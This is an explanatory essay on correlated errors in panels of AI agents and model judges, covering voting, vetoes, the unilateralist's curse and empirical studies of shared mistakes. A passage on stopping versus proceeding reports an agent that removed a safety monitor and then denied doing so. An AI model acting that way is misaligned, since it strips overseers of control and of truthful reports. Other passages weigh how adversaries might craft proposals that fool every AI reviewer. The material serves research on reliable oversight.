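Requiring more approvals as a precaution can backfire when reviewers' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In one of Li and Hai's examples, nine approvals out of nine are weaker evidence of quality than eight.

Suppose each reviewer approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Reviewers who wrongly object to a good proposal mostly do so for separate reasons, so a large panel usually has some objectors. Most bad proposals are obviously bad and get few approvals, but some mislead nearly everyone. If almost the whole panel approves a proposal, it may well be one of these.

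The following figures apply Li and Hai's formula to a very large panel of such reviewers. Each is the probability of a given level of approval for a good proposal divided by the probability of that level for a bad one. The correlations are between the reviewers' underlying scores.

| Share of the panel that approves | Correlation of 0.4 on good and bad proposals | Correlation of 0.2 on good proposals and 0.6 on bad ones |
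|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 28 | 8.8 |
| 95% | 73 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 436 | 0.8 |

If good and bad proposals are equally common and κ is 9, the panel should accept a proposal only when the figure is at least nine. With equal correlations, that means approval from at least 80% of the panel. With unequal ones, it means approval from between 84% and 89%. The panel should then reject a proposal that 95% of its members approve, which nobody would guess from the idea that more agreement is always better. (If the reviewers were independent, a margin of two votes would be enough on a panel of any size.)

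Rejecting proposals for being too popular would be odd, and the measurements give little reason to do so in general. Li and Hai found nearly equal average correlations among pairs of openly available models from different families, about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. But the correlations vary between pairs and tasks, and someone who wants to get a bad proposal past a panel will look for one that fools every member. Developers should therefore worry about unequal correlations most where someone may be trying to deceive the reviewers.

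### The unilateralist's curse

So far the group has wanted to act and the dissenter has hesitated, but the roles can be reversed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows about it.

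The problem arises whenever each member of a group can act alone on behalf of all. The most optimistic member then determines whether the action happens, and that member is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the action's value. Good intentions don't prevent this, since one member's honest mistake is enough to cause it.

Suppose each of the eight agents can delete the folder on its own, and someone needs it. If each agent is independently wrong 30% of the time, the chance that at least one deletes it is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. If deletion required at least five of them to agree, the chance would be only 6%.

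Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each member should become less willing to act alone in such situations. Members might discuss the matter first or follow a group decision. A member who can do neither can still reason from the fact that nobody has acted. If an agent wants to delete the folder and knows that seven independent peers examined it and left it alone, the odds are 161 to one that the agent is wrong. This only works if the peers did consider the question, because a folder that nobody else had noticed would also still be there.

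Correlated errors make this problem smaller, though they also make a consensus less trustworthy. If all eight agents always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them would delete a needed folder would be 30% instead of 94%.

### What a veto costs

The simplest protection against a lone optimist is to let any agent block an action. But this gives the same power to the most pessimistic agent. If any of 20 agents can veto an action, and each raises a false alarm about 5% of good actions, independently of the others, the share of good actions that they block is

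1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Under Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's principle, members should also be less willing to act alone to spoil a good initiative. Askell and colleagues likewise reject the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

Whether a veto is worth having depends on how many bad actions it prevents. Suppose the 20 agents catch every bad action, and a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a wrong omission. The veto is then better than having no reviewers only if more than about 7% of proposed actions are bad.

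Requiring more than one objection quickly reduces the share of good actions the agents block, to 26% with two objections and 7.5% with three. But then an agent can't stop the others when it alone has seen the deciding fact, as may happen in a hidden profile. For many tasks, a better compromise is to let one objection pause the action until another agent or a person has checked the reason for the objection. A false alarm then delays the action but doesn't block it.

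### Deferring to stop and deferring to proceed

An agent needs less evidence to justify stopping than to justify going ahead. Suppose again that it needs 90% confidence before it deletes something. If it starts at 95% and one independent peer that is right 70% of the time objects, its confidence drops to 89% and it should stop. An agent that starts at 70% would need two such peers to agree with it before it could proceed.

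The agent also has less need to know whether its peers are independent when they object. If an agent with a 70% record wants to delete the folder and seven peers object, the chance that deletion is right is 0.6% if their votes are independent and 50% if they act as one voter. Both are far below 90%, so it should stop in either case. If the seven urge deletion instead, their independence can determine whether the chance reaches 90%. An agent with much stronger evidence, such as a reliable test, might still be above 90% after a correlated group objects.

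An agent usually needs no one's permission to wait, even when it needs permission to act. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with those that restrict it. If a message of doubtful origin tells Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would follow that request from any user. By the same reasoning, an agent can often pause when a peer asks it to, even though the peer has no authority over it.

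But "stop" and "proceed" are unreliable labels. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. Turning off a safeguard also stops something. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If seven peers had told that agent to stop the monitor, a rule of always deferring to requests to stop would have allowed the removal. The agent should instead ask which course people can more easily reverse and which leaves them able to step in.

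An agent has the least reason to defer when the group wants it to keep quiet. Suppose an agent thinks it has found a dangerous fault, and seven independent peers say there is none. It should believe them, since its chance of being right is only 0.6%. But if missing a real fault would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless report, the expected harm from staying silent is about six times that from reporting. The agent should tell someone what it found and that seven peers disagree, unless such reports have become so common that people no longer read them.

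## How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Seven votes against one make B 99.4% likely if the agents err independently, but only about 71% likely if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Which figure to use depends on how correlated the agents' errors actually are, and researchers have spent the past few years measuring how often language models make the same mistakes.

In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) used Condorcet's theorem as an early, indirect test of whether models make independent errors. They took a majority vote among models that classify the mood of financial news, ranging from small specialised programs to GPT-4. The vote brought only marginal gains, and they concluded that the models weren't independent. But independent models can also gain little from a vote when some are much more accurate than others.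 For example, if three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, well below the best of them. Researchers have to compare the models' mistakes directly to find shared errors.

### Measuring shared error

Raw agreement between models is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes, because most agreement between accurate models is on correct answers. Researchers have three better measures, but each leaves something out.

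Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each model is right on 700. Both are right on 595 questions and both are wrong on 195. On 117 of those 195, they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | Calculation | In this example | If the models were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Same answers ÷ all questions | 71% | 52% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Same wrong answers ÷ questions both got wrong | 60% | 33% |
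| Error correlation | Shared errors above chance ÷ the most there could be | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | Agreement above chance ÷ the most there could be | 0.4 | 0 |

Agreement when both are wrong ignores right answers, so accuracy can't inflate it. However, it doesn't reflect how often both models fail, and it is useless for a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers are always the same. The error correlation works for yes-or-no questions and is the number that the formula for effective votes requires. Its weakness is that it treats two different wrong answers as the same mistake. (The calculation in the table is for models of equal accuracy.)

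Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted similarity to avoid both problems. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, their formula for final answers is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

In the example, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the similarity is (0.712 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.4. Where possible, Goel and colleagues use the probabilities models assign to the options instead of the models' final answers. Two models that assign "yes" probabilities of 49% and 51% are nearly identical, although their answers differ. If the probabilities are 99% and 51%, both models answer "yes" but with very different confidence.

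In the example, the two models give the same answer to 712 questions, and that answer is right for 595 of them, or 84%. If the models erred independently and their wrong answers were spread evenly, a shared answer would be right 94% of the time.

### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections. In the collection from the company Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. In Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Almost every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

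In the same study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies. This is weaker evidence of shared error, because people can reasonably disagree about a résumé and the models may share an opinion that the human raters didn't hold.

Names can be a poor guide to which models are alike. On Helm, text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A dissenter who counted them as two opinions would effectively be counting one twice.

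In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel like those that developers use as judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

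All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such pair on average. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them (91%). On the other 29, all nine chose the same wrong answer. One reason seems to be that the models share a tendency to answer "contradiction" too often. On the pairs that every model missed, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", though it was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

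The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In Kohli's simulation, a majority of independent voters with the same individual accuracies was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better chatbot response, the nine votes were again equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, but this comparison favors people. The majority of annotators determined the right answers, so a mistake shared by most of them could never be counted. The same answer key may also exaggerate the models' shared errors on ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't fully explain those errors, though, because the nine votes were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

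Models' errors can overlap just as much in specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the baseline for chance is higher than one third, because two models guessing among three wrong options would average 67%. The reported 87% is still well above that.

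A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%, and the vote did better than 11 of them, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But an AI that disagrees with its peers, meaning models about as reliable as itself, should compare the vote with a typical model instead of the best one. By that standard the vote helped, although shared errors still made the vote much less accurate. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

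At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group knows the answer. But 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so a lone dissenter shouldn't treat the figure as evidence that it is right.

Combining strong judges doesn't remove the problem either. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten juries of three from the five best judges in a set of small models. The most accurate jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

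### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Two models may fail the same question simply because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed versions of the Hugging Face and Helm collections to allow for this. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study by Kim and colleagues.) They used a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

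Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

This result may understate how correlated the models are, because Jo and colleagues had to infer how hard each question was from which models failed it. If every model has the same blind spot, the formula treats the affected questions as hard and doesn't count the shared failures as correlation. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, but the correlation among them reappeared as they added models from other developers.

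They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement, so they leave open whether the models on Helm really share blind spots. In the Hugging Face collection, which has more varied models, they found clusters that seemed to follow the models' origins instead of their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that some of the shared error there is real.

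Kohli measured difficulty independently of the models, by how much human annotators disagreed about each sentence pair. On the main dataset, difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale. Across all three sentence datasets, at least two-thirds of the gap remained unexplained. Questions can be hard for models without being hard for people, but the difficulty of the sentences for people was clearly not the main cause of the gap.

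Why agents make the same mistakes matters less to a dissenting agent than whether it can recognise the questions on which its peers are unreliable. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Each agent is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and the agents err independently within each group. Each agent is then right on 70% of all questions, and the correlation between any two agents' errors across all questions is 0.19.

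If the dissenter can't tell an easy question from a hard one, a seven-to-one vote makes B 93% likely instead of 99.4%. B is almost certain if the dissenter knows the question is easy, but the vote provides no evidence if it knows the question is hard. So even when errors are correlated only because some questions are harder than others, the dissenter has reason to discount the vote, unless it can judge well how hard the question is.

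### When one model casts all the votes

Repeated answers from the same model are the clearest example of shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models 529 questions that called for rough estimates of quantities, and collected 2.5 million answers. They divided each error into a part that the model repeated every time it answered the question and a part that varied between attempts.

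For a typical model, errors that repeated across answers to the same question accounted for about 91% of the variation in its errors, so 30 answers gave only about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 answers reduced the average error by 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the errors on each question had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth.

The 30 answers varied independently, but around a usual answer that was wrong. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about 17% of the repeated error in a typical model.

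Copies of an AI model have made the same choices in several cases. Of 30 Anthropic agents, 18 gave a branch of code the same name. In a writing workshop, multiple agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance about its subject. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to build something impressive, more than half built either compilers or programs that draw images by simulating light.

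Because these were choices rather than mistakes, they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that many copies can agree on a plan for reasons unrelated to its merits. Similar choices can also cause harm when agents compete for the same resource. In one experiment, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue, which accepted only 117 of them. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on its models.

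Voting can still help when one model casts all the votes, as long as its mistakes vary. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that with enough samples, a vote gets a question right if the right answer is the model's most common one. The vote can therefore succeed even when the model is usually wrong, if its wrong answers are scattered. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, one model's estimates of how many objects were in a container varied widely, and combining 30 of them reduced its error by 21.7%, though the test had only 15 questions.

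A developer can also give the same model different information for each vote. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether speakers in recordings of city council meetings were officials or members of the public. They classified 1,761 speakers in three ways:

- The model heard the speaker along with five labelled examples from a fixed collection. It was right 84.7% of the time.
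- It heard the speaker along with others who spoke at around the same time in the meeting, using its own earlier guesses as their labels. It was right 86.7% of the time.
- It heard three consecutive speakers, with its earlier guesses for the first and third, and classified the one in the middle. It was right 85.2% of the time.

The majority vote of the three methods was right 87.7% of the time, 2.2 points above their average accuracy. Three independent votes would have gained almost nine points. The majority vote was only one point more accurate than the best single method, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Different inputs therefore made the model's votes somewhat complementary, but far from independent. The third method also relied on labels from the second, so the two shared a source of mistakes.

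### What makes errors less alike

Errors are more independent when a second answer comes from a different model than when the same model is resampled. In the estimation study, the error correlation was about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Li and Hai found a similar difference when models approved or rejected proposals.

Whether the other model comes from a different developer seems to matter much less. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family of models and 0.39 between families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and the most similar were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Li and Hai found no clear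 effect of belonging to the same family after allowing for capability and subject.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote so that a large family can't dominate a panel. This makes sense if errors are much more alike within families than between them, but in Kohli's panel the difference was small. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's value from 2.18 to 1.93 votes.

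Mixing models can also mean including weaker ones. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one of the models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures of two to five models they tried was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. In mixtures of five models, the error depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy and hardly on how correlated their errors were.

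Changes to the prompt have mostly failed to produce independent errors. Rewording Kohli's prompt, reversing the order of the options or adding randomness left the panel worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similar failure when different attempts by one model at competition mathematics were given different strategies. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave agents five different ways to break down a problem and saw a 4.6% improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of prompts tested.

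New information is more likely to help when errors come from missing information. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law depended on a government resolution that wasn't in the prompt, and another depended on a recent court ruling that the models' training probably didn't cover. Another model with the same gap couldn't have corrected these errors, but an agent that had read the relevant document might have. The city council study only modestly supports giving agents new information, because its three methods gave the model different context but not decisive new facts.

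Tools help only with the step they take over. In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, models listed the factors in an estimate and a program multiplied them. The error increased because the models had chosen the wrong factors. A calculator wouldn't have prevented the mistake over units that Liu's four models shared, but a program that checked units could have.

Agents also don't become independent when they act as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that every judge favored models similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. One cause that Kim and colleagues describe is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the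 same mistake.

### Do better models share more errors?

Goel and colleagues tested 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models' mistakes were more alike, even though the measure of similarity corrects for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Having the same developer had a much smaller effect.

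One possible explanation is that progress removes the mistakes peculiar to each model faster than the ones models share. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic study of markets for expert services, assumes this. Goel and colleagues looked for other explanations and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different internal design, called Mamba, didn't seem to prevent it.

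The trend may not continue. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied largely on multiple-choice questions, and the difficulty problem that Jo and colleagues describe applies to both. In the Colombian law study, Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models clustered together regardless of developer, but this adds little support for the trend because they measured raw agreement, which is naturally high among accurate models.

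Agreement between models can become more reliable as they improve, even if they share a larger proportion of their errors. The following figures compare two pairs of models on yes-or-no questions.

| | Each 70% accurate, error correlation 0.3 | Each 95% accurate, error correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong, out of 1,000 | 153 | 31 |
| Chance that an answer they share is right | 78% | 97% |
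| Chance that the second is right when the first is wrong | 49% | 38% |

The stronger pair of models is much safer to rely on overall, but each model is less likely to catch the other's mistakes. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones should therefore let fewer errors through, but adding a second strong reviewer may not catch most of those that remain.

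## Whether an agent can detect shared errors from the answers alone

Researchers who measure shared errors have an answer key. Kohli could tell when all nine judges were wrong because human annotators had labelled the sentence pairs. Without the labels, Kohli could not have distinguished those unanimous votes from the correct ones. An agent outvoted seven to one usually has no labels. To discount the seven votes properly, it needs to know how often its peers err together, but it may have only their answers from which to estimate this.

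### Why the votes can't settle it

The dissenter wants to know the ratio of how often the seven agents are all right to how often they are all wrong. It can't learn either frequency from a single question, because the seven answers are identical in both cases.

Even votes on many questions may not reveal whether agents share errors. Suppose seven agents have voted on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 800 of them, each agent is independently right 70% of the time. On the other 200, all seven give the same answer, either because the questions are easy and everyone is right or because they are traps and everyone is wrong. The votes are the same in both cases, and the agents are unanimous on about 266 questions. Those unanimous answers are right 99.9% of the time if the 200 questions are easy, but only 25% of the time if they are traps.

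Changing which answer is correct doesn't change the votes, so no analysis of the votes alone can rule out either case. The agents' accuracy records could rule one out, since they average 76% if the questions are easy and 56% if they are traps, but compiling those records requires someone who knows the right answers.

Resampling one model also can't show whether its most common answer is correct. If 800 of 1,000 resamples answer B, the model is right on that question either 80% or 20% of the time, depending on whether B is correct. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the pattern of splits is identical in the two cases.

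### Too few splits

Votes on many questions can at least show that agents agree suspiciously often. Sasahara and colleagues call this a *dissent deficit*, meaning that a panel splits less often than independent agents would. If a split again means at least two agents on each side, K independent agents who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q should split on this share of questions:

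1 − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q).

The subtracted terms are the chances that at most one agent is wrong and that at most one is right. If eight agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they would split on 74% of questions. If they split on only 50%, they split about as often as 5.4 independent agents with the same accuracy would.

That figure can be much higher than the effective number of votes, though the two are easy to confuse. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, 14 advisers were each right 70% of the time, and their underlying scores had a correlation of 0.5. They split on 63% of questions, compared with 95% if they had been independent. This matched the split rate of 6.6 independent advisers, but by the usual formula their votes counted as only about 2.7 independent ones. All 14 were wrong together on about one question in 66,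 compared with one in 20 million under independence.

Independent advisers can also show a deficit of splits when questions differ in difficulty or advisers differ in accuracy. The 14 advisers in the earlier example of mixed difficulty, who are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the rest, split on only 73% of questions instead of 95%. As an example of unequal accuracy, suppose three of four advisers are always right and the fourth is always wrong. They never split two against two, whereas four independent advisers who are each right 75% of the time would do so on 21% of questions.

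Advisers may not be independent even if they split evenly at least as often as independent advisers would. Sasahara and colleagues describe four advisers who are all right 50% of the time, evenly split 40% of the time and all wrong 10% of the time. Each is right 70% of the time, and they split evenly more often than independent advisers with the same accuracy would (40% against 26%). But their unanimous answers are wrong one time in six, compared with about one in 30 for independent advisers.

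To correct for these complications, an observer needs to know how accurate each agent is and how hard the questions are, which usually requires known answers. Sasahara and colleagues leave open whether an observer without them could distinguish shared errors from mixed question difficulty by how splits increase with panel size. They haven't yet tried the diagnostic on real panels.

### Asking agents to predict the vote

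Agents can provide information besides their answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer. They then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. The rule needs no answer key and works on a single question.

They illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (no, Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (yes). The figures below come from their model of ideal reasoners, who know how people would vote if each answer were true but don't know which answer is true.

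| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite right answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The voters' predictions of the vote differ between the questions because their background knowledge differs. In the Philadelphia case, they know that 95% of people would vote yes if yes were true and 67% would if no were true, so their predictions fall between 67% and 95%. The actual yes vote is 67%, below all the predictions, which shows that the answer is no.

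With people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. A vote can count the same information repeatedly, as it did with the art questions. Every judge knows that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price. An art professional shown a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time.

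However, the rule assumes that some voters know the truth and expect the majority to miss it. It could also choose the answer of a dissenter that made a mistake. In the running example, A gets one vote in eight, or 12.5%. If the agents predicted on average that 5% would answer A, the rule would choose A even if the dissenter had reached it by mistake. And if all eight agents answer B, the rule can never choose A, because B's 100% can't be lower than the predicted share.

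### Testing the rule on language models

Naman Goel (2023) found in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* that a related idea helped two early model families, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. He divided the probability that a model gave an answer after the question by the probability that it gave the same words after a bare question mark. This ratio favours "The Hague" over the more common "Amsterdam" as the seat of the Dutch government. On a benchmark of popular misconceptions, choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. But the method corrects one model's preference for familiar phrases and doesn't use a panel.

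Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the original rule on panels. They drew 25 answers to each question from each of five open models, and also pooled all 125. They compared a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None of these methods consistently beat a single answer. The next table shows the results for individual models on 100 factual questions from BoolQ and 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

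| Model | BoolQ: one answer | BoolQ: majority | BoolQ: surprisingly popular | Exam: one answer | Exam: majority | Exam: surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 10.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% | 28.2% | 25.1% | 22.8% |
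| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 21.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% |

The study used so few questions that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. On BoolQ, the surprisingly popular rule scored about two points higher than a single answer on average, but each score has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points.

Every model did far worse than a coin toss on the exam. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the rule and chose the surprisingly unpopular answer, they got 80% right. But the exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the remaining yes-or-no questions are disproportionately ones that mislead models. The reversed rule did no better than chance on the other question sets. An agent would therefore need to know what kind of question it faced before deciding whether to apply the rule or reverse it.

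The models predicted each other's answers much better than they judged whether their own were correct. Their answers were correlated even when there was no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The correlation between some pairs of models was as high as 0.35, after allowing for how often each model chose each letter.

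These results seem to conflict with the gains that Liu found from voting across models, perhaps partly because the types of question differed. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues seem wrong to consider such questions the most favourable case for voting. Many of Liu's problems had a wide range of possible wrong answers. Liu also found that a formula based on the models' accuracy, their error correlation and how often they shared misconceptions predicted the panel's accuracy to within 2.8 points on average, but measuring those three quantities requires an answer key.

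### Learning when to overturn a majority

Past cases with known answers can also show which kinds of debate tend to end with the majority wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions separately, debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those.

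He and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise such cases. They used decision trees instead of a language model, hoping the classifier wouldn't share the agents' blind spots. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it raised new arguments and how many agents switched sides without giving a reason. The most useful features counted how often agents endorsed the reasoning on each side.

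The classifier overturned 48 majorities and was right 39 times, which raised overall accuracy by 1.71 points, from 74.3% to 76.0%. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 164 majorities but was right only 70 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues set a separate threshold for each question set using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all the sets, also chosen with hindsight, gave a gain of 1.08 points. The classifier also relies partly on a language model, since GPT-4o supplied eight of its features. Without those features, the gain was 1.43 points.

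A larger limitation is that the classifier always accepts a unanimous answer. Even if it had identified every correct minority, it would have corrected 175 answers and left about 275 wrong.

### Letting unreliable agents abstain

*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a version of the jury theorem for agents that can decline to vote. Each agent answers practice questions and learns whether it was right. It then votes only if it is confident enough that its accuracy is above one half. For example, an agent might consider every accuracy equally plausible at first, then get three practice questions right and two wrong. It should then be 66% confident that its accuracy is above one half, so it votes if the required confidence is 50% and abstains if it is 75%.

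Karge shows that the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−M²/(2S)), where S is the sum over all agents of (T − 1)(2p − 1)² + 4.

Here M is the average lead that right votes would have over wrong ones, T − 1 is the number of practice questions, and p is an agent's accuracy. The bound approaches 1 as the panel grows if the agents' average accuracy stays clearly above one half and competent agents have some minimum chance of voting.

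In Karge's simulations, half of the agents are right 75% of the time and half are right 35% of the time. After 19 practice questions, with a voting threshold of 50%, about 99% of the strong agents vote but only 9% of the weak ones. This raises average accuracy from 55% for the whole group to 72% for the voters. The simulated panels did far better than the bound, which guarantees only 17% for 50 such agents. Guaranteeing 95% would take nearly 800 agents.

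None of this addresses shared errors, because the theorem assumes that agents err independently. In the running example, all eight agents have 70% records, which justify voting. After enough practice they would all vote, and the result would still be seven to one even if the seven had made the same mistake. Karge leaves correlated sources and tests on language models to future work.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

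A system can also avoid acting on a doubtful consensus without working out which answer is right. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Debate to Decision* with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Their agents debate and state a probability for each option, and the system averages those probabilities.

Suppose a developer has 99 past questions with known answers and wants the set of options the system keeps to include the right answer at least 95% of the time. The developer ranks the average probabilities that the agents gave the right answers, from highest to lowest. If the 95th is 10%, the system keeps every option on a new question to which the agents give an average probability of at least 10%. If they give B 92% and A 8%, only B remains and the system acts on it. If they give B 85% and A 15%, both remain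 and a person decides between them. If no option remains, a person reviews the whole case.

The set will contain the right answer to a new question with at least 95% probability. This guarantee holds even if the agents' errors are correlated or their stated probabilities are inaccurate, but it requires that the past and new questions were equally likely to have come in any order. An agent that calibrates on last year's questions therefore has no guarantee if this year's are of a different kind.

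The 95% guarantee is an average over all questions, including those the system sends to a person, so the system can be right less than 95% of the time when it acts. Suppose it sends 900 of 1,000 questions to a person, always with the right answer in the set, and acts on the other 100. It could be wrong on half of those 100 and still meet the 95% target. Because the guarantee is an average, it can also fail for a particular subject. It applies to a round of debate chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

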